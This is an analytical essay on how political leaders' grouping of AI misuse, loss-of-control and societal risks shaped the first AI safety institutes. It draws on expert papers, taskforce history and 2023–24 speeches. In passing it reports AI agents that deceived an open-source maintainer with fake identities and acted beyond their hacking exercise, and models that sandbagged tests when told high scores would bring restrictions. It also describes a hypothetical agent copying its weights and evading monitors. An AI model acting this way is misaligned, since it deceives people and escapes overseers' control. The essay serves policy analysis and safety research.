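# How political leaders' grouping of AI misuse and misalignment risks shaped the first AI safety institutes

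## Three groups of AI risk and how to test whether words shaped institutions

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and do or fund research on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Less than a year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one. In speeches and summit declarations from the period when the institutes were emerging, heads of government and ministers often mentioned together the criminal use of AI, the loss of human control over it, and damage to jobs, privacy and public debate. They offered state testing of the most capable models as an answer to at least some of these dangers.

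Bundling here means treating several risks as one subject. It may have shaped what governments asked the institutes to do, what the institutes tested and how much money they got. It may also have had little effect, if scientists, companies and civil servants settled those things for their own reasons. Araujo and colleagues described the new institutes in detail but did not address why they emerged.

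### Misuse, loss of control and societal harm

The risks fall into three groups: misuse, loss of control (with misalignment as one of its possible causes) and societal harm.

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system as a tool. In late June 2026, a criminal whom the security company Sysdig calls JadePuffer broke into a victim's database server and held the data to ransom. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps by itself, did most of the rest. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of attack code and fixed one failed step in 31 seconds. The attack was still misuse, even though the agent did much of the work, because a person wanted the harm and picked the target.

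Misalignment, unlike misuse, occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as a propensity, a tendency to behave in certain ways, and give two common causes. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing the people who graded them but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal even when developers reward the right thing. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

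The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), accidentally produced a far more serious case. In July 2026 it was running agents through hacking exercises on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had set the agent the goal of solving the exercise, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent adopted the aim of getting malicious code into public software on its own.

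How much this proves about the models is debatable. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI also cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. Scientific American sensibly pointed out that agents can cause damage without having an agenda of their own.

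Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues still treated it as a hypothesis in February 2026, so the example here is imagined. An agent with access to cloud computing copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, onto rented machines in several countries. It hides its activity from monitors and keeps working after its developer shuts down the original. Part of this has happened in a laboratory, where a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. Bengio and colleagues think the full scenario requires three things: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.

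Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. AISI's agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but staff stopped every run within an hour of an alarm on the 28th. Conversely, a perfectly obedient system might escape because its owner ordered it to. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds "pure malfunctions", breakdowns that involve no misaligned goal. The remedies also differ. Better training addresses the cause, misalignment, while limits on a system's access, live monitoring and emergency plans guard against the outcome, loss of control, and can work even on a system whose tendencies nobody understands. Official language has tended to blur this distinction. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to its upcoming meeting, named "loss of control" as a risk but described it only in terms of alignment.

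Experts also disagree about what counts as a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, includes any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The July incident nearly meets that definition. Apollo Research instead uses a scale that runs from "deviation", which causes limited harm, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. AISI's agents would fall at the lowest end. The narrower meaning, in which nobody can stop the system, is more useful for judging institutes, because otherwise every misbehaving agent counts as a loss of control, which again confuses the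 cause with the outcome.

Societal harm comes from ordinary, widespread use of AI, such as bias, disinformation, or loss of privacy or jobs. Several studies that Bengio and colleagues review found falling employment since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. Other research, from the United States and Denmark, found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment, so the size of the harm is contested. Such harm differs from misuse and misalignment because no one meant to hurt young workers and the models did what their buyers wanted.

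### When a criminal's agent goes too far

The ransomware attack points to a harder case. In *JADEPUFFER*, Sysdig's own account, Clark (2026) found that the agent neither saved the key it used to encrypt the victim's data nor sent it anywhere, so paying the ransom could not have brought the data back. Extortionists depend on victims believing that payment works, so the agent may have undermined its operator's plan. But Clark could not see the operator's instructions, and a careless or merely destructive operator would explain the same facts.

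Suppose the instructions are known. A criminal tells an agent to lock one company's files and demand money. The agent does so and then, without being asked, attacks two of the company's suppliers, whose passwords it found along the way.

The attack on the first company is misuse, while the attack on the suppliers is misalignment because the agent departed from what its user wanted, even though that user is a criminal. There is also a loss of control if nobody, including the criminal, the victims and the police, can still stop the agent. Control has not been lost if the criminal can switch off the server the agent runs on. But if the agent has copied itself onto the suppliers' machines and nobody can find all the copies, what began as misuse has led to a loss of control.

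The line between misuse and misalignment also depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If all of these count, an agent that does exactly what a criminal asks is misaligned, because its developer meant it to refuse, and the distinction disappears. A workable rule is to call it misuse when an agent obeys a bad order and misalignment when it departs from its orders, though a single event can involve both.

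### Three strengths of bundling

Political leaders have varied widely in how strongly they connect these risks. The weakest connection is a simple list. A minister who says that AI brings cyberattacks, biased decisions and runaway machines has not claimed anything about how these risks are related, so almost any set of institutions would be consistent with the statement.

A stronger form gives the risks a common cause, usually the capabilities of the models. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the UK summit in November 2023, traces both intentional misuse and problems of control partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood". The idea has some merit, because the same skill lets an agent break into a network for a criminal or break in unasked. AISI found its July incident by accident while measuring that skill. But capability is only one of the three conditions for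 loss of control, and it explains societal harm poorly. The effect on young workers, for example, also depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how institutions respond.

The strongest form of grouping gives the risks a common remedy, which is for the state to test the models. Only this form gives civil servants something specific to build. But a common remedy does not follow from a common cause. A test may establish that a model can break into a network without establishing whether a criminal will ask it to, whether it would do so unasked, or how it will affect the job market. The UK government's introduction to its summit confined the meeting mainly to two of the three groups, misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international and domestic processes. Even for those two groups, the step from a shared cause to a single testing programme needs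 explaining, and political language had the most room to influence that step.

"Testing" covers several activities. One is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, regardless of who or what might cause it to do so. For example, testers give the model a hacking exercise and count its successes, sometimes with filters turned off to find the most it can do. The result is relevant to both misuse and loss of control.

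A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted. Testers might give it tasks that make no sense and check whether it falsely marks them as complete. The results are harder to trust because leading models often recognise that they are being tested. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions.

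Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Testers examine them by trying to get around them, and this work mainly addresses misuse. AISI's July runs included no criminal request for a model to refuse. An institute's mix of these three activities is therefore a better guide to the risks it works on than the list of dangers in its founding text.

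### From a taskforce to a network

The main events run from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2024:

- **24 April 2023:** the UK government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **June 2023:** it names the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as chair.
- **September 2023:** it renames the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" is its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day.
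- **November 2023:** the UK hosts the summit at Bletchley Park. The UK and the US announce their institutes, the British one growing out of the taskforce.
- **Early 2024:** Japan sets up an institute in February, and the European Union launches its AI Office, which also has regulatory powers.
- **May 2024:** Singapore designates its existing Digital Trust Centre as its institute.
- **November 2024:** the International Network of AI Safety Institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco.

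The story ends in 2025, when the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The first entry is hard to fit into a simple account in which words produced institutions. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* had "safe AI" in its full title, but it made the taskforce responsible for speeding up the country's own AI capability. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a plan to develop models that could rival ChatGPT, with health care and education as likely beneficiaries. In the UK government's later *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the work to the coming safety summit, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of a duty to children and grandchildren as well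 as economic growth. The speeches of late 2023 cannot have produced the first £100 million, though they may have redirected it.

### Four tests of influence

**Did the words come first?** A speech cannot have caused a decision that preceded it. But *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, shows that coming first is not enough. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly of "pink-eyed terminators", and no policy followed immediately. British regulators and legislators continued to worry mainly about matters such as bias and transparency. Then ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 and alarm spread. An event such as ChatGPT's release could have prompted both the speeches and the institutes, so the speeches could have come first without influencing the institutes.

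If an institute's mandate (the official statement of its purpose) repeats an unusual phrase or pairing of risks from a leader's speech, the two texts are probably related. Shared common words like "safe" and "trustworthy" are very weak evidence. Even a close match doesn't establish the direction of influence, because the same officials may have drafted both texts or borrowed the wording of both from an expert paper.

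**Did countries that grouped the risks differently build different institutes?** If a government that put innovation or fairness first built the same kind of testing institute as one that stressed catastrophe, the words look less important. But there are only a handful of cases, and they are not independent. Araujo and colleagues judge that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes as well as the British one, so any similarities may come from copying.

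**Did the work change when the words changed?** The 2025 renamings let us compare the same institutes before and after. This is probably the most informative of the four tests, because the country and much of the organisation stay the same. But a new government can change the language and the priorities together, and models improve in the meantime, which gives testers another reason to change their work.

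### What else could explain the institutes

The most obvious rival explanation is that researchers grouped the risks first, and leaders and institutes both drew on their advice. In that case, an institute's documents should resemble the technical papers more closely than the speeches, and include details from those papers that no politician mentioned.

Another possible explanation is that company interests shaped the institutes' work. The British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers, and they work closely with the industry whose models they test. Araujo and colleagues call this relationship productive but note critics' worry that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. If companies set the agenda, the institutes' tests should follow those that developers already run on their own models and leave out subjects that developers would rather avoid.

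The expertise of existing agencies could also have shaped the institutes. The US government placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, so standards would probably be a large part of the institute's work whatever the president said about the dangers of AI. Critics have also complained that the institutes overlap with standards bodies, as they would if governments had mostly extended work already under way.

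The last rival explanation is that the institutes tested what was easiest to measure, and it may be the hardest to rule out. Testers can score a hacking exercise in days. It is much harder to find out how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Detecting AI's effect on young workers takes years of employment data, and economists still disagree about the results. An institute that did what it could measure would run many capability evaluations, fewer propensity evaluations and hardly any studies of societal harm. From the outside, it would look much like an institute whose political leaders had told it that capabilities were the source of every risk.

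## Expert papers and government analyses before the Bletchley summit

Political leaders adopted the grouping from researchers, who had worried about misuse and loss of control together for half a century. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for British policymakers, traces both concerns to 1972. The idea that mattered for the institutes was the newer one that a single kind of test could warn of several dangers at once. The researchers who argued this in 2023 applied it only to misuse and misalignment, and they explained why they left out societal harm.

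### Accidents, misuse and structure

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents was "a prevailing approach in the field". Their examples of misuse were faked videos used for political disruption and drones turned into mobile bombs. By accidents they meant harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. This category is wider than misalignment, because a car can fail to recognise a pedestrian without pursuing a wrong aim.

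Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the split between misuse and accidents missed a great deal, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a third category, "structure", for the incentives and competitive pressures around a technology. Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War. The trains worked and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one contested reading helped cause the war.

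A more recent case was the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Investigators found that the self-driving car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Testing the vision system would not have revealed that the brake was off or why.

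Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore meant structure as a way of looking at any harm, including apparent accidents, and only partly as a third category of harm. But their non-military examples (lost jobs, monopolies and eroded privacy) are close to what the British government later called societal harms. To address these, they wanted collective norms, new institutions and more historians and social scientists in the discussion.

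### An extinction warning without a mechanism

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ritchie and colleagues record that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

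The sentence does not describe how extinction would happen. People afraid of engineered viruses and people afraid of a runaway system could therefore both sign it, which probably helped it collect hundreds of names. It groups risks by severity, which leaves out bias and lost jobs. It also offers no remedy beyond giving the matter priority, so an official could not have used it to design an institute.

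The statement, which Sunak later quoted in a speech, more likely affected policymakers' mood. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects it with the "state of panic" among them when he announced the summit in June. A technical paper from the same month provided the details that an institute could use.

### One set of tests for two risks

That paper was by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. By "extreme" they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order. Their argument runs in four steps:

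1. Developers of general-purpose models cannot fully predict which skills a new model will have. Some of these may be dangerous, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people or helping to design weapons.
2. A dangerous skill causes extreme harm only when somebody or something applies it. Either a person does so deliberately, which is misuse, or the model does so without such a person, because training failed to give it the intended aims.
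3. Both routes need the skill, so one set of capability evaluations informs both risks.
4. Whether a model would take the second route is a separate matter. It needs tests of propensity, which they call alignment evaluations.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it were misused, misaligned or both.

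Harm requires a sufficient capability and either a user who misuses it or a misaligned model that applies it. If a government establishes that a model lacks the capability, it need not investigate criminals or the model's aims. This saves work and is a good reason to test capabilities. If the model has the capability, the test has established only one necessary condition for harm, and does not show whether a user will misuse the model or whether the model is misaligned.

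Even the reassuring half holds only if the testers have found everything the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its results. Even when both routes rely on the same capabilities, the level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous can differ between them. A human user can supply what the model lacks, as the operator in the JadePuffer attack did. A model acting alone has to manage every step itself or get people to help. It would also benefit from skills that are less useful to a criminal, such as recognising when it is being tested.

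The argument fails completely when applied to what a model would do unprompted. Two models that each solve eight of ten hacking exercises get the same capability score, even if one stops when it gets stuck and the other starts attacking computers outside the exercise. In July 2026, some of AISI's agents behaved like the second model.

Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest part of the work. They note that if an AI agent says it doesn't object to being shut down, that is little evidence of what it would do if it had a convincing chance to prevent it. They suggested testing models across a very wide range of settings, setting traps in which misbehaviour looks possible, and studying models' internal workings. The early work they reported was mostly on capabilities. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4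 and Anthropic's Claude could spread copies of themselves. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on hacking, and Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. A government starting to test models in 2023 would have found far more existing work to use for steps 1 to 3 than for step 4.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" uses the label "alignment evaluations" in a way that can mislead, because it includes checks on whether a model resists malicious users, which are tests of safeguards. An institute could do a good deal of "alignment" testing without learning what a model does when no one is trying to make it misbehave.

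On societal harm, Shevlane and colleagues set aside "structural risks", citing the 2019 essay that Allan Dafoe, one of their number, had co-written. They explain that evaluating a model reveals less about these risks because they depend so heavily on factors outside it. They also excluded harm from a model's incompetence, which left only misalignment from the old accident category. They wanted policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, fund outside evaluation and make audits compulsory, but did not recommend that governments run the tests themselves. A politician who offered state testing as the answer to all three groups of risk therefore went beyond the paper, both by having the state run the tests and by extending them to societal harm.

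### The discussion paper of October 2023

The British government put the three groups into one document, *Frontier AI* (2023), on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. The document's web page describes it as a discussion paper that "does not represent government policy". Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, who had both co-written the paper on model evaluation. Other reviewers included the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. According to the acknowledgements, the reviewers only gave comments, so their involvement does not show that they endorsed the headings.

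The UK government's *Frontier AI* groups risks into three categories. "Societal harms" covers a degraded information environment, disruption to jobs, and bias. "Misuse" covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. "Loss of control" covers people gradually handing decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and then finding it hard to take them back. It also covers AI systems actively working to reduce human control.

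For the second process, a system needs the "disposition" to act that way and the "capabilities" to succeed. Shevlane and colleagues had made the same pairing five months earlier, using the terms propensity and capability, but the drafters connected it more closely to misuse. A system might acquire the disposition through unintended goals, or because a bad actor, such as a terrorist group, gave it an objective like self-preservation. Misuse is therefore one of the causes of loss of control, and hacking skill is listed under both risks.

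The first process, by contrast, requires no dangerous capability or hostile aim, only firms that save money by delegating to AI. The paper compares it to climate change, where many people may see the problem and still struggle to stop it. The paper classifies it as loss of control, but it is also a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and a government would learn rather little from a capability evaluation about how far it had gone.

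Elsewhere the drafters used "misalignment" very broadly. They wrote that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", since developers did not intend it, and they also called recommendation algorithms and faulty medical software misaligned. By that usage almost any defect counts, so researchers working on runaway AI and on biased hiring software appear to share a subject. The broad usage may have been meant to satisfy both camps, but it does not give them a common test.

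The paper was more careful about evidence than its headings might suggest. It called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", warned that behavioural tests cannot explore every possible vulnerability, and concluded only that more research was necessary. Sunak announced the creation of an institute the day after the paper was published, so its publication cannot have caused that decision. Earlier drafts may have done so, or the same advisers may have been behind both the paper and the institute.

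The UK government also used sources other than outside researchers. It released the discussion paper as one of three parts of a report, and another part, on the security risks of generative AI, drew on intelligence assessments. Security officials had their own reasons to think about weapons and cyberattacks. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, released on 27 October 2023, repeated the three headings as examples of what the summit would address.

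The government's borrowing from experts is clearest in its definitions of frontier AI. In September, according to the technology news site UKTN (2023), it defined frontier models partly by "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety". A paper by Anderljung and others from earlier that year, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, described models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The wording is too close to be chance. By October the government defined frontier models only by comparison with the best existing models, much as Shevlane and colleagues had in their paper on model evaluation, which Anderljung also co-authored.

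But officials had other schemes to choose from, including one that Janjeva and colleagues had proposed in August and the government did not adopt. It sorted risks by whether they arise during a system's design and training, on its first deployment, or over the longer term as it spreads through society. It recommended a shared record of incidents, measures of job displacement, impact assessments before release, and a ban on autonomous agents in parts of critical infrastructure. Model testing would have been one of many tools. Two of the five authors, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, had also worked on the model evaluation paper, so the two papers came from overlapping groups of researchers.

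### How the ideas reached Downing Street

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This list roughly covers all three groups of risks, five months before the discussion paper.

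Accounts of the meeting differ, and neither settles who first proposed what. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised the visitors by turning the conversation to risks and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. That version relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting, and it has Sunak asking why the three had signed the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety did not publish until six days later. They may have signed in advance and Sunak knew, or the sources may have confused two conversations. Ritchie and colleagues were also close to the debate, since they wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung and a co-author of the model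 evaluation paper worked.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) stated in its first progress report, published on 7 September, that its department had only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth took over the taskforce in June. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student who had paused a PhD to join in April. With so little expertise of its own, the department was bound to adopt the risk categories of the people it hired.

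Hogarth already had a public position on advanced AI when he was chosen. In March he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The first seven members of his advisory board were Bengio, Christiano, three senior figures from national security (among them Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ), a family doctor, and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit. According to TIME, Clifford went on to lead the negotiations there. Hogarth named nobody for expertise in employment or discrimination.

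The Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners had a similar focus. ARC Evals would work on catastrophic risks, the security firm Trail of Bits on hacking, and the Center for AI Safety on links with other scientists. Societal harm had a small place, as the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project was to help develop "social evaluations". Divya Siddarth, one of its founders, also co-wrote the model evaluation paper, as did Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI and later became AISI's chief technology officer. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners (Hogarth, 2023). The official summary lists their fields as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

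The advisers appear to have brought some of their language with them. The September report warned against AI companies "marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same image in October. The idiom is common in Britain, so the overlap alone proves little, but in this case the advisers' text came first.

Before the summit, The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers had disbanded a group of eight experts once expected to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms. The group had been a forum for discussing societal harm. The timing suggests a change of priorities, though it does not establish that ministers disbanded this board to make way for the other.

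### Did companies and aligned funders set the agenda?

The campaign group The Citizens (2023) called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected to its ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and has spent heavily on catastrophic AI risk. Byline Times (2023) reported that Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, had received $10 million from Google since 2016. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first researchers, had helped Mila get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism.

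Others objected more to the effect than to the motive. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that Gina Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, complained that monopoly power was not "on the table" at Bletchley. Ben Brooks of Stability AI thought that officials were focusing on "a small basket of speculative risks". Brooks also spoke for a company, though one with no seat at the May meeting, so industry did not have a single position to impose. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues contrast the talk of a turning point for humanity with the results, which were voluntary commitments and light-touch institutes. The version of the charge I find hardest to dismiss is that alarm about future models, combined with no binding rules for present ones, suited the companies well.

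The authorship of the model evaluation paper also supports the critics. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the three companies whose heads went to Downing Street. Those companies had reason to avoid discussing market power, one of the risks the paper leaves out. Yet the paper gives a sound reason for the omission. It also calls for compulsory outside audits and suggests that regulators may one day have to approve risky training runs, which companies seeking only to avoid scrutiny would not have proposed.

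In the taskforce's defence, Hogarth's report presented government testing as a neutral party's check on the companies and placed all appointments under the department's rules on conflicts of interest. Bengio, on joining the board, told the press that investment in AI's capabilities had far outrun investment in protecting the public. The split between types of risk was also already standard in 2019, so it did not originate with company funding in 2023. But funding can determine which of several old ideas has trained advocates ready when a prime minister seeks advice. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes roughly that complaint. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that the schools of thought behind them receive "outsized resources".

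In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made nearly the opposite charge, accusing Open Philanthropy of buying a global campaign of fear that hurt the industry. Sacks cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll did not cover grants, and the two countries could differ for many reasons. Fortune (2025) also printed a defence of the funding, which described it as support for nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

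The companies' influence over access to their models is easier to document than their influence over the choice of risks. After the May meeting, British officials asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. According to TIME, officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They judged it more important to stay on good terms with the companies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, later told the magazine that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

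## Speeches by political leaders, 2023 and 2024

In the autumn of 2023, leaders repeated the experts' grouping of risks in public speeches, but most left out part of it. Sunak grouped misuse, loss of control and societal harm together in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society in London, and again a week later in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), at the close of the Bletchley meeting. Between the two speeches, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, spoke at the American embassy in London and, according to the White House transcript, did not mention loss of control. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already quoted the extinction warning in September, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, without saying what might cause extinction.

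India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, focused on misuse in his December 2023 speech, *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (PMINDIA, 2023). South Korea's president mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), but still announced a safety institute.

| Speaker and date | Risks, in the order named | Stated likelihood | Remedy |
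|---|---|---|---|
| von der Leyen, 13 September 2023 | Extinction, after a list of the internet's harms (disinformation, harmful content, lost privacy) | "Very real threats" | The EU's AI Act, a global expert panel, support for responsible innovation |
| Sunak, 26 October 2023 | Chemical and biological weapons; terrorism; cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse; loss of control | Loss of control only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" | A British institute to test models, a summit, an expert panel |
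| Harris, 1 November 2023 | Cyberattacks; bioweapons; faulty health-insurance decisions; deepfake abuse; wrongful imprisonment; disinformation | The last four already happening; no estimate for the first two | A US institute to write testing standards, plus separate measures for hospitals, labelling and government use |
| Sunak, 2 November 2023 | Bias and misinformation; misuse; loss of control | None | Joint testing of models before release, an expert panel, more summits |
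| Modi, 12 December 2023 | Deepfakes; cyberattacks; data theft; terrorists with AI tools and weapons | None | A global framework, with testing protocols for frontier AI |
| Yoon, May 2024 | A deeper digital divide; fake news made with deepfakes | "Growing concerns" | A Korean institute within a global network, shared norms |

### Sunak's path from weapons to a testing institute

In October 2023, Sunak gave one sentence each to weapons, terrorism and crime, then about seven to the possibility that humanity "could lose control of AI completely". He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement, but told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen.

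He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious however low the odds, and because many of the biggest developers had themselves issued the warning. His reasons for having the state test models were different. He said that only the companies were testing their products, that they were racing each other, and that they did not always understand what their models could become capable of. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. That is a good argument for testing whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, where a government may know things that a company does not. It is a weaker argument for testing whether a model would resist its operators, because governments had no special knowledge of that subject in 2023.

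Sunak mentioned bias only when he described the remedy, not when he listed the dangers. He said the institute would find out "what each new model is capable of" by "exploring all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. He thus gave the institute a wider job than the dangers he had used to justify it. This is the strongest form of bundling, because he proposed a single remedy, capability evaluation, for all the risks.

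Testing also took the place of legislation. Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because nobody could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The mixed list of risks probably made that position easier to defend. In 2023, governments understood discrimination in hiring well enough to legislate against it, but they barely understood loss of control. Treating both as part of one poorly understood subject made research look like the sensible first step for each.

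Sunak had been connecting the risks since the summer. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he cited warnings ranging from damage to "our values and freedoms" to "the most extreme risks of all". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he began with jobs, moved on to misuse, and then described systems with abilities their creators had not foreseen. From there, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he turned to risks that "some would call existential". Unforeseen abilities were also the first step in the argument Shevlane and colleagues had published a few weeks before.

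In April the government presented its £100 million taskforce mainly as a way to build up British AI. In his June speech, Sunak described the same £100 million as spending on AI safety and said it was more than any other government was spending. Of all the speeches, this one comes closest to showing that a leader's words changed an institution's direction. But Sunak may have been announcing a change that ministers and advisers had already agreed, and the headline of the government's April announcement had already mentioned "safe AI".

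At the end of the summit, Sunak added bias to his list of dangers and put it first, alongside misinformation. Loss of control still came last, but he no longer called it unlikely. Harris had spoken about present harms the day before, and Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, recorded Sunak telling her that her speech was "incredibly significant". The change need not have been a concession to her, since he had already ordered risks from milder to graver in June and had named bias in October when he described the institute's work.

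### Harris and the word "existential"

Harris described cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons", and said that people often called these the "existential threats of AI". Many researchers who used that phrase in 2023 were thinking at least as much of systems that escape human control. Harris did not say who or what would carry out the attacks, so a listener worried about runaway AI could have thought she meant that, although her examples are the usual ones for misuse.

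Harris then described four harms that were already happening and asked whether they were not existential too: an older man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake images, a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, and a flood of false content leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction. She concluded that safety had to mean "the full spectrum of AI risk". She was sorting risks by when they occur and whom they hurt, so she put the abusive partner and a bioterrorist in different groups even though both misuse AI.

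Loss of control was missing from the White House's briefing before the speech as well as from the speech itself. According to Bilbassy-Charters, who was reporting for the travelling press, an unnamed White House official said that "many voices" wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats "such as cyber-attacks or bioweapons", and that Harris would argue for dealing with "both categories of harm". The official described only two categories, and neither description mentioned a system acting against its operators' wishes. Officials may have doubted the risk, or they may have thought "catastrophic" already covered it.

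Joe Biden listed similar risks. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), two days before Harris spoke, he covered weapons, hacking, deepfakes, privacy, discrimination and jobs. He had come closest to raising loss of control at the United Nations that September. According to Fox Business' *President Biden warns UN to 'make sure' AI does not 'govern us'*, he wanted people to govern AI and "not the other way around". When he returned a year later, he described risks "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons", in The American Presidency Project's text of the speech.

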